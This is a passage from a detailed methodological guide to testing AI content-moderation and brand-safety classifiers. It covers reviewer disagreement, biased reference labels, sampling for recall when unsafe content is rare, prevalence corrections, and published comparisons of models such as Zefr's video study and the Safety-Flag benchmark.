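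Larger models were not always worse on questions where people disagreed. Across all three disputed questions, Gemma's medium model matched or beat its largest on five of six scores, but Qwen's largest was the best of its family on four of six. The medium Qwen model, which came closest to people's votes on intolerance, was also poor at the easy questions, finding only 56% of the posts about Saxony, against 86% for the largest. It may answer "no" more often, which would give it a good Brier score on intolerance if most people saw none in most posts. Both model families are also old now.

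*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on four moderation datasets. All four became less certain as human reviewers disagreed more, which is useful for deciding what to send to a human. But when a model chose a label that none of the reviewers had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading models.

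### Whether an item has one correct label

The way a team settles disputes between reviewers can change a classifier's score more than a better model would. Suppose a model flags only the 30 pages that both reviewers flagged and 20 of the 40 disputed pages. If the team labels all the disputed pages safe, the model has 60% precision and 100% recall. If the team labels them all unsafe, the model has 100% precision and 71% recall.

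Disagreements between reviewers are usually settled by majority vote. This takes little effort, gives every item one label, and corrects many careless mistakes by individuals. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. But the errors often aren't independent. When most reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the majority label is wrong but looks reliable. The label also depends on who the reviewers are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used language models to check whether sources supported a search tool's claims, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one human reviewer on 82% of claims and with another on 94%. The two reviewers labelled separate samples, which may explain part of the gap, but the model also applied a stricter standard than the first reviewer on borderline claims.

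An expert ruling fits moderation better in one respect, because labels should reflect what the policy says, and the person who wrote it has more authority on that than three contractors do. Berlin and Swanda take this view and treat disagreement as a sign that the policy needs another ruling. The objections are cost and the risk of mistaking one person's taste for the rule. Kumar and colleagues found that experts also disagree among themselves.

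The third option is to drop the single label and score the model against the spread of votes, as Ruiz and colleagues did. Its supporters argue that a 3–2 split contains information, and that a majority vote can erase the view of a minority group that understands an insult better than other people do. Splits are also common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply in a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. But the spread includes careless votes along with thoughtful ones, and measuring it takes more than two or three reviewers per item. It also leaves open how to turn the votes into a yes-or-no decision, which an advertiser still needs when choosing whether to bid on a page.

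Scoring classifiers against the majority vote sometimes leads to the same conclusion as using scores that account for how far people agreed. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech classifiers trained on a language model's labels with ones trained on human labels. Those trained on the model's labels did better in three of four cases under both scoring methods.

Requiring a single label per item can also change which model looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines items for which a single reviewer would consider more than one label reasonable. When people and models must choose one, they may choose differently even though they understand the item in the same way. For example, suppose that ten of 100 pages could reasonably be either flagged or passed, and reviewers pass all ten. Model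 X flags those ten and gets everything else right, so it agrees with the reviewers on 90% of pages. Model Y passes the ten but gets five clear pages wrong, so it agrees on 95% and looks better, even though it made five real mistakes and X made none.

Guerdan and colleagues compared letting raters select every label they found reasonable with the ordinary method of asking for a single label, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The models that the ordinary method picked performed up to 31% worse on later decisions, such as which outputs to filter. That figure rests partly on simulation, because the existing datasets held only single labels from people. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values.

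The proposed remedies require little extra work. A new labelling project can add a "maybe" option and tell reviewers to use it whenever yes and no are both reasonable. A project that already has single labels can collect answers with and without the "maybe" option for about 100 items and use them to estimate the rest, which worked almost as well in the experiments. Each advertiser can then decide how to treat "maybe" without anyone having to relabel the items.

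For a classifier that applies a written policy, the policy owner's ruling should probably decide every case that the policy settles. The remaining borderline cases have no correct label for an expert to find, so it is probably best to accept either label or apply the advertiser's own tie-break, and to report error rates for these cases separately.

### Labels that flatter a system

Even a careful-looking test can use reference labels that favour the system under test. This happens most often when reviewers see the system's verdict before they decide. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, reviewers first labelled the chatbots' replies independently and agreed only moderately with a model doing the same job. They then reviewed the disputed replies with the model's labels and reasoning in front of them, and judged many of its labels acceptable. The paper rightly warns against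 treating this second round as independent agreement. The result can't show whether the model's arguments were good or the reviewers deferred to it.

Reopening only the disputed items can also only raise the model's score, because items that the model and the reviewers both got wrong are never rechecked. A fairer review hides which label came from the model and includes some items on which everyone agreed.

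Labels from another language model are a problem when the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misjudges 50 of 1,000 pages, including 40 that both misjudge. They disagree on only 20 pages, so the model under test appears 98% accurate when it is 95% accurate. A perfect model would score only 95% against the same labels. Berlin and Swanda insist on models from different companies for this reason, but some shared errors will remain because companies train on much of the same text.

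The last way concerns the human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test. If the reference label is the majority vote of three reviewers, each reviewer is scored against an answer that their own vote helped to set. Three people labelling by coin toss would each match the majority 75% of the time, while a model labelling by coin toss would match it 50% of the time. Using different people from the same team removes this effect, but they may still agree with the reference labels more than outsiders would. Krippendorff notes that close acquaintances and people with a stake in the outcome agree more than strangers do, and colleagues also share unwritten habits. Both effects make human reviewers look better than they are, which suits a company that sells human review or a mixture of people and AI. A fair baseline uses reviewers who had no part in making the reference labels, and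 it is worth checking whether Zefr's human reviewers met this condition.

### When a model can supply the labels

Model-made labels are still sometimes the better choice, as with the very detailed policies that Berlin and Swanda's models followed more consistently than people did. The models' advantage was smaller outside non-violent crime. For harassment, three models were not unanimous on 38 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 43 for three people. For hate speech, the figures were 14 and 23. Consistency does not show that the labels are correct, however, and Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

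The basic check is to have at least two people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels, then test whether the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked a model's labels on 90 chatbot responses, with two people checking each response. Kappa was 0.71 between the model and the people and 0.76 between the people. Kumar and colleagues ran a larger version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (medians of 0.60 and 0.58). Untrained crowdworkers did worse, so the people in this check need to know the policy well.

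A model can match human agreement and still give unreliable reference labels if people often disagree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, found a kappa of 0.52 between its labelling model and an expert on one question, and 0.54 between two experts. With agreement that low, neither the model nor an expert could supply a firm reference label, and the question itself needed revising.

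When Zhang and colleagues checked their GPT-4.1-based labels against five people, they left out every text that most of the five had marked "uncertain", so their agreement figures describe the clearer cases. A team using model-made labels should also report the share of texts marked uncertain. It should check flagged and passed items separately, because overall agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when few items are unsafe.

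Labels shouldn't come from the model under test or a closely related model, even if they pass these checks. If reviewers can label only part of the test set, they should label the items on which the models disagree and a random sample of those on which they all agree, because checking only disagreements would miss mistakes that every model makes.

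## Drawing a test sample when unsafe content is rare

If 1% of pages are unsafe, reviewers labeling a random sample read about 99 safe pages for every unsafe one, but the team can use only the unsafe pages to measure how much the classifier misses.

Searching for unsafe content, for example by looking for slurs, fills a test set quickly, but mostly with easy cases. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that a dataset restricted to posts with known hate words leaves out hateful posts that don't use them, so a classifier that only recognises the words can do well on it. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech detectors on tweets drawn at random from a single day and found that the usual academic datasets had greatly overestimated their performance. On the random tweets, Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, often beat academic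 classifiers that had outperformed it on the older datasets.

### What a random sample costs

A random sample avoids this problem because every page has the same chance of being in it. Its cost depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a recall of about *r* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a team needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

unsafe items. For a recall of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139. Finding 139 unsafe pages at 1% prevalence takes about 13,900 random pages. At 30 seconds a page, one reviewer would need nearly three working weeks, and the labels need at least two reviewers. Halving the margin quadruples the work. If only 0.1% of pages are unsafe, the sample grows to 139,000.

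Measuring the false-alarm rate takes much less labeling because safe pages are plentiful. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same 13,900 pages would give a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. Precision also takes little labeling, since reviewers only need to check flagged pages. For the classifier in the running example, which checks 100,000 pages and has a precision of 15.4%, about 200 random flagged pages give a margin of error of five percentage points.

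Tests therefore tend to measure recall badly. The random sample of Nigerian tweets in *NaijaHate* (2024) contained only 49 hateful examples, and the researchers couldn't afford to label more tweets. With 49 unsafe items, an estimated recall of 50% has a margin of error of ±14 percentage points.

### When the sample contains no errors

The formula above doesn't work when reviewers find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The rule of three works instead. If *n* random items contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

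*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit for small medical trials. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above 30 or so. For 300 items the limit is 0.99%, so the true error rate could still be about 1% even if the sample contains no errors.

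Suppose reviewers check 300 random pages from the 94,150 that the classifier passed and find nothing unsafe. As many as one per cent of the passed pages, or about 940, could still be unsafe. The classifier caught only 900 unsafe pages, so its recall could be as low as 49%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise unsafe pages when they see them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule to medical researchers and tells them to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. A moderation team should likewise ask how thoroughly its reviewers checked each page, for example if they reviewed 300 pages in an afternoon.

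For violations that are very rarely viewed, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence. It warns that small changes in this limit from one period to the next may mean nothing.

### Sampling flagged and passed pages separately

Reviewers can save a lot of reading by sampling flagged and passed pages at different rates and weighting the results. This is called stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum.

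In the example, the classifier flagged 5,850 pages and passed 94,150. A team labels 500 from each group, so each labelled page from the flagged group represents 5,850/500 = 11.7 pages, and each from the passed group represents 94,150/500 = 188.3. If 77 of the 500 flagged pages are unsafe, the classifier caught an estimated 77 × 11.7, or about 901, unsafe pages, compared with the true number of 900.

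Everything then depends on the passed pages:

| Unsafe pages among the 500 passed | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 188 | 83% |
| 2 | 377 | 71% |

The true recall is 90%, but no possible sample of 500 passed pages gives an estimate close to that. Only 100 of the 94,150 passed pages are unsafe, so there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none and the classifier appears perfect.

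*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same problem in searches for legal documents, where lawyers have to show that they found nearly everything relevant. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to label fewer of the documents it left out, because a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. In one scenario, the search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses another 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it leaves out. The true recall is 25%, but estimates based on 100 labeled documents from each group average 31%.

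A team should therefore report an interval along with the estimate, but the usual plus-or-minus formula isn't suitable. It gave an upper limit of 107% for recall when applied to one set of results from a 2009 evaluation of legal search tools. Webber recommends simulation instead. The method starts from a weak assumption, which adds half an unsafe page and half a safe one to each sample. A computer then draws thousands of plausible values for the number of unsafe pages in each group and calculates recall for each draw. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, finding no unsafe pages among the sampled pages that the classifier passed gives an interval of about 65% to 100%, and finding one gives about 50% to 98%. With intervals this wide, a reader is unlikely to call the classifier perfect or treat the 83% estimate as precise.

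Labeling more passed pages and fewer flagged ones helps a bit. Webber found that putting 80% of the labels in the passed group gave close to the narrowest interval in a range of cases, though it makes precision harder to estimate. With 800 passed pages labeled in the example, finding one unsafe page among them would lower the estimate to 88% instead of 83%.

### Looking where misses are likely

The estimate for the passed group is unreliable because each labelled page represents so many others. A team can make it more reliable by dividing the group again, so that most of the misses fall into a small stratum that reviewers can sample heavily.

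The classifier's own score is one way to do this. Pages that scored just below the threshold for flagging are more likely to be unsafe than pages that scored near zero. A second detector, built differently, can pick out others that the first was confidently wrong about. Suppose the team puts both kinds in a "near miss" stratum of 4,150 pages, and that this stratum really contains 90 of the 100 misses. The remaining 90,000 passed pages contain the other 10. The team still labels 1,000 pages in total:

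| Stratum | Pages | Labelled | Each stands for | Unsafe found | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,850 | 500 | 11.7 | 77 | 901 |
| Passed, near miss | 4,150 | 200 | 20.75 | 4 | 83 |
| Passed, all others | 90,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are typical for this design, and they give an estimated recall of 901/984, or 92%. One more unsafe page in the near-miss stratum would lower the estimate to 90%, a drop of two points instead of 17. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 137 pages to about 70. Achieving the same reduction without the extra stratum would take four times as many labels on the passed side.

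However, the team doesn't know that the last stratum is nearly clean. Finding no unsafe pages in a sample of 300 is still consistent with a rate of 1%, or 900 of the 90,000 pages, which would put recall below 50%. A single unsafe page in that sample would lower the recall estimate to 70%. The extra stratum therefore makes the estimate much better on average, but it doesn't make the worst case any easier to rule out. Ruling it out takes more labels in the large stratum. If 3,000 pages sampled there were all clean, the upper limit would fall to 90 unsafe pages. The second detector also helps less if it misses the same kinds of unsafe content as the first, as two language models might.

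Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, turn this into a practical recipe. The EU law requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall. Their method has four steps:

1. Score all the passed content with a classifier, and sort it into equal-sized groups by score.
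2. Label a small pilot sample, such as 50 items, from each group.
3. Use the pilot to estimate how much the labels vary within each group. Give more of the remaining labels to groups that are larger or more mixed.
4. Multiply each group's unsafe share by the group's share of all passed content, and add up the results.

They tried it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, with a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The best versions of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate how many toxic comments remained. The saving was smaller on comments from six Reddit forums, between 15% and 42%, perhaps because the scoring classifier was trained on a different forum. A poor scoring classifier wastes labels but doesn't bias the result, since people still decide which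 items are unsafe.

The method works outside moderation too. In a simulation from *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 texts from each of ten score bands instead of sampling at random reduced the reported spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

Pinterest gives every post its own chance of selection instead of grouping posts into bands. To set that chance, Dobi and colleagues multiply the post's views by a risk score from the company's existing safety models, adding a small constant to the score so that even a post with a very low score can enter the sample. They weight each sampled post by one divided by its selection probability, which cancels out the preference for risky posts. Over a year of daily runs, using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample as selecting by views alone.

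Sampling can favor risky posts too heavily. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, sampling with the unmodified risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with ignoring the score. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the unmodified score, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. The few low-risk posts in the sample had very large weights, so the estimate depended on a handful of them. An out-of-date risk score did less damage, widening the interval by up to 63% but leaving the estimate about right.

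For still rarer content, *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) uses the labels collected so far to update each item's probability of selection. The method is for problems with as few as one positive in a million items, where any fixed sampling plan would probably waste most of its labels.

### Estimating prevalence with an imperfect classifier

Sometimes a team wants to know how much unsafe content there is, for example to compare two news sites. The share of pages that the classifier flags is a bad estimate of this. In the example, the classifier flags 5.85% of pages, but only 1% are unsafe.

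If the error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the figure. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The classifier flags a share of the unsafe pages equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the safe pages equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

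Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With 5.85% of pages flagged, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, it gives an estimated prevalence of 0.0085/0.85, or 1%.

But if the specificity is really 0.96 and the sensitivity is unchanged, the same flagged share implies a prevalence of about 2.2%. If the specificity is 0.94, the formula gives an impossible prevalence, slightly below zero. An error of one percentage point in specificity, which would be easy to make in a small test, can double the estimate or make it negative. Sensitivity matters much less when violations are rare, because it applies only to the few pages that contain them.

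Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how uncertain the corrected figure is. They write about language models that grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a classifier that labels pages. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1).

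Here *q* is the flagged share among *n* machine-labelled pages, *p* is the corrected prevalence, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. People labelled *m*₀ safe pages to estimate *c* and *m*₁ unsafe pages to estimate *s*. When violations are rare, the middle term dominates, so most of the human labels should go to safe pages. In the example, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about 11 safe pages for every unsafe one. Dobi and colleagues also base the size of their validation sample on how many safe posts they need.

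A team can also use the margin to tell when the classifier isn't worth using. Suppose people label 10,000 random pages. If the team uses those labels to estimate the classifier's error rates and then corrects its verdicts on all 100,000 pages, the estimated prevalence is 1% with a margin of 0.53 points. If the team ignores the classifier and counts the unsafe pages among the 10,000, the margin is 0.2 points. The classifier raises so many false alarms that using it makes the estimate less precise. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, the corrected margin would be 0.12 points, and the classifier would be worth using.

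Lee and colleagues found the same thing when they checked seven model judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough to beat using the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A team that does use a model's labels should correct the resulting score before reporting it. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

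Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and monitors the error rates. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. The classifier in the example is far above the first threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a measured prevalence of 5.85%. Dobi and colleagues also estimate the error rates on posts drawn the same way as the main sample, because a convenient test set may be easier to classify than the posts people see.

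Reusing one set of error rates for different kinds of content is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the practice on exam questions answered by two models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for the first model's answers and 1.38 for the second's (a judge that guesses scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2). In one such comparison, sharing the error rates produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Similarly, a team that compares a tabloid with a medical site should check the classifier's errors on each, or it may mistake a difference in false alarms for a difference in content. Fiedler advises reporting the sum of sensitivity and specificity for each group, with its uncertainty. When the sum is close to 1, the correction divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies any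 error.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to do this, and it never needs to estimate sensitivity or specificity. People label a small random sample, the model labels everything, and the difference between the two on the small sample shows how to adjust the estimate. In its general form,

prevalence = *h* + λ(*M* − *m*),

where *h* is the share that people labelled unsafe in the small sample, *m* is the share that the model flagged in the same sample, and *M* is the share that it flagged overall. The number λ sets how much influence the model has. At zero, the estimate uses only human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, in effect sets it to 1.

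Suppose people label 2,000 random pages and find 24 unsafe, or 1.2%. The model flags 125 of those pages, or 6.25%, compared with 5.85% of all 100,000. Since the sample has a higher share of flagged pages, it probably has a slightly higher share of unsafe ones too. Setting λ to 1 lowers the estimate from 1.2% to 0.8%. This correction is too large because most of the model's flags are false alarms, and a few extra ones are only weak evidence of extra unsafe pages. The best λ here is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 1.14%.

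*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any λ chosen in advance, even if the model is biased. A bad λ only makes the estimate noisier. In the example, setting λ to 1 gives about five times the variance of using human labels alone, by the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a version that chooses λ from the data and is essentially never worse than using human labels alone.

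Although the method is never worse than using human labels alone, it may be hardly better. With the best λ and plenty of machine-labelled pages, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones. For the example's classifier, that is only 13%. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the saving would be about 81%. The method also accepts scores instead of yes/no verdicts, and these may correlate better with the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs, so a team can run a pilot first to see whether the method is worth using.

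The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but it assumes that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the content in question, or that the team knows each item's chance of selection and weights the items accordingly. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights so that people can label more of the items on which the models are least certain.

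Lee and colleagues show what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose the human-labelled set is half unsafe and half safe, like many benchmarks. The model flags 90% of the unsafe half and 5% of the safe half. That is 47.5% overall, against the true 50%, so it seems to flag slightly too little. With λ at 1, the method adds 2.5 points to the 5.85% and reports a prevalence of 8.35%, when the truth is 1%. The older correction gets 1% from the same set, because it needs only the two error rates, which don't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe content. But those rates must be the same in the benchmark as in real content, and Fiedler's results are a reason to doubt that. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct.

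A weighted sample of human labels is probably the better choice for a classifier with as many false alarms as the one in the example. The statistical corrections become a good option once the model rarely flags safe content.

### Protecting the test set

A test sample should come from the content the classifier will judge. For an advertiser, that means the pages in its own bid requests, before any filter has removed some of them. *NaijaHate* notes that Twitter may have deleted some hateful tweets before the researchers collected theirs, which would make their estimate of prevalence too low.

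The team also has to decide whether to sample pages or views. Meta and YouTube sample views. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, called YouTube's method "thoroughly sensible". Even a sound method can have gaps in coverage. For example, Meta's figures leave out private messages, and the company doesn't sample every part of its platforms for every kind of violation.

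Next, the team should divide its labelled items into a set for improving the prompt and a sealed set for the final test. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 139 unsafe pages, and each prompt has a true recall of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91% by luck. Real prompts make many of the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the winner's score on the set used to choose it is still biased upward. Once the team has used the sealed set to make a change, it needs a new sealed set.

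Near-identical items weaken the test in two ways. If one copy of a post is in the prompt-writing set and another is in the sealed set, the final test partly measures memory. Copies within the sealed set make it look larger than it is. For example, if 40 of the 139 unsafe items are the same viral video, the classifier is tested on only about 100 distinct unsafe items. The team can keep one copy and give it extra weight if the video gets that many views, but the margin of error has to reflect the smaller number.

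A general-purpose model may also have been trained on a public benchmark and its labels. Few companies publish their training data in enough detail to rule this out, so it is safer to use items posted after the model's training data ends. When the company releases a new model, the team needs newer items, because the new model may have been trained on the old ones. A team can also compare the model's scores on older and newer items. A large drop on the newer ones may mean that the model had memorised some answers, but it could also mean that the content has changed.

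Precision measured on a balanced benchmark needs reweighting to match the real prevalence of unsafe content. On 500 unsafe and 500 safe pages, the classifier in the example would flag 450 of the unsafe ones and 25 of the safe ones, for a precision of 95%. To match a prevalence of 1%, each false alarm has to count 99 times, and precision falls to 450/(450 + 2,475), or 15.4%. Because that figure rests on only 25 false alarms, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 23%. Even a classifier that scored 100% precision on the benchmark, with no false alarms on the 500 safe pages, could have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. At 1% prevalence and 90% recall, its real precision could then be as low as 60%.

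## Choosing a model: what published tests show

Published tests can help a team narrow down which models to try on its own test set, but they go out of date quickly. In 2023, Deepak Kumar and two co-authors found that language models outperformed the older toxicity classifiers, according to Levi and colleagues. Few teams would consider any of those models now. The tests below mostly cover models at least a generation old, so their rankings matter less than the kinds of mistakes the models made.

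### Zefr's test on 1,500 videos

In a 2025 Zefr study, Levi and colleagues tested general-purpose models on classifying videos for advertisers. They used 500 videos in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and were in a dozen languages, with about a third in English. Professional reviewers labelled each video after watching up to the first 60 seconds, and the models judged the same footage.

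Each model received the video's title, description, thumbnail and audio transcript. The Gemini models also received the video file. The GPT and Llama models accepted only still images, so they received a frame from each shot. The prompt asked yes/no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a yes to any question in a category marked the video as risky.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on death, injury and conflict | Cost for 1,500 videos |
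|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |

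The models' overall F1 scores range only from 0.86 to 0.91. But GPT-4o missed about 100 of the 276 risky videos about death, injury and conflict, while Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 14. In the other two categories, GPT-4o caught 92% of the risky videos. An airline that wants to avoid war footage would see little sign of GPT-4o's weakness in its overall score.

Much of the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in this category seems to come from the images. With text alone, their F1 scores were nearly the same (0.79 and 0.77). Adding the video raised Gemini's score to 0.91, while GPT-4o scored 0.76 with still frames added. The frames accounted for $381 of GPT-4o's $419 cost, but its overall F1 was 0.87 with or without them. A team should therefore test its model with and without images before paying for them.

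Some of the mistakes resemble those a keyword filter would make. All six models labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because of the word "addiction". Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama gave the same label to a video titled "grass dealer", which was about a lawn care company. The Gemini models labelled adult content about sex toys as children's content, and every model failed to recognise a children's story because the storyteller wore a furry costume. Today's models may well classify these videos correctly, but similar ones are easy to collect and useful in a test set.

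The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between models. The reviewers' own labels served as the reference labels, except where a senior colleague checked a sample and corrected them. In one case, a reviewer passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that all six models correctly flagged, and the senior colleague corrected the label. If similar mistakes remained among the videos nobody rechecked, correct model answers were counted as errors. The gap between 0.91 and 0.98 is therefore probably too wide.

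Zefr also sells brand-safety services, and the industry's usual product combines human review with software. A finding that people are more accurate and models are much cheaper suits a company in that business. But Zefr released the dataset, so a competitor or customer can rerun the test with newer models.

### The same scores at 1% prevalence

More than half of the videos in Zefr's test were risky. Estimating how a model would perform in a stream where only 1% are risky requires its false-alarm rate, which the study doesn't report but which we can calculate from its other figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the 823 risky videos, or about 807. Its precision was 0.84, so those 807 made up 84% of the roughly 960 videos it flagged. The other 154 or so were safe, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 23% of the 677 safe videos.

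At that rate, 100,000 videos, 1,000 of them risky, would produce about 22,500 false alarms and 980 correct flags, so precision would be about 4%. The table repeats the calculation for three other models. The last column shows the cost of having a person check every flag at 65 cents each, which is what Zefr's reviewers cost per video.

| | Risky videos caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision | Cost of the model | Cost of checking its flags |
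|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 980 | 22,500 | 4% | $3,800 | $15,200 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 950 | 17,100 | 5% | $1,800 | $11,700 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 850 | 8,900 | 9% | $1,700 | $6,300 |
| GPT-4o | 830 | 6,400 | 12% | $28,000 | $4,700 |

The F1 ranking of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o reverses when risky videos are rare. On Zefr's test set, Gemini scored 0.91 and GPT-4o 0.87. At 1% prevalence, their F1 scores would be about 0.08 and 0.20, because GPT-4o flags far fewer safe videos. The higher F1 doesn't make GPT-4o the better choice, since it would miss 170 risky videos and Gemini would miss 20. Even the human reviewers' published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.4% and, at 1% prevalence, a precision of only 29%.

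In three of the four rows, having people check the flagged videos costs more than running the model. Every combination is still cheaper than having reviewers watch all 100,000 videos, which would cost about $65,000. GPT-4o-mini with human checks would cost about $8,000, but it would fail to flag 150 risky videos, so no reviewer would see them.

These figures are only illustrative. The published precision and recall are averages over three categories with different false-alarm rates. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate works out to about 19% in the two adult categories and 32% for children's content. The safe videos may also be unusually hard to classify. Zefr sampled them within each risk category, so many probably resemble risky videos, as the lawn care video does. A typical cooking or football clip should cause fewer false alarms, but the rate would have to fall from 23% to about 1% for half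 of Gemini's flags to be correct.

### Models that err in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) reports both kinds of error directly and covers a wider range of models. Its test uses about 1,400 items, roughly 200 from each of seven public benchmarks, with about as many harmful items as harmless ones. The items include requests to chatbots, offensive dialogue, statements about social groups and descriptions of everyday wrongdoing. One benchmark, XSTest, contains harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Every model was given the same items and the same instruction, and had to either flag each item or not.

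The seven benchmarks define harm differently, and Hu kept each one's labels. A single instruction can't match all of them, so the test measures how a model judges harm by default more than how well it applies a particular policy. To check the label conversion, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Their kappas with the converted labels were 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, one of the chatbot benchmarks.

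| | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags almost everything, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, which contains no slur. Both are small open models, and neither is a good choice based on this table. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-5.4-mini are more useful to compare. Their accuracy differs by only three points, but Gemma wrongly flags almost three times as many harmless items and misses fewer than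 half as many harmful ones.

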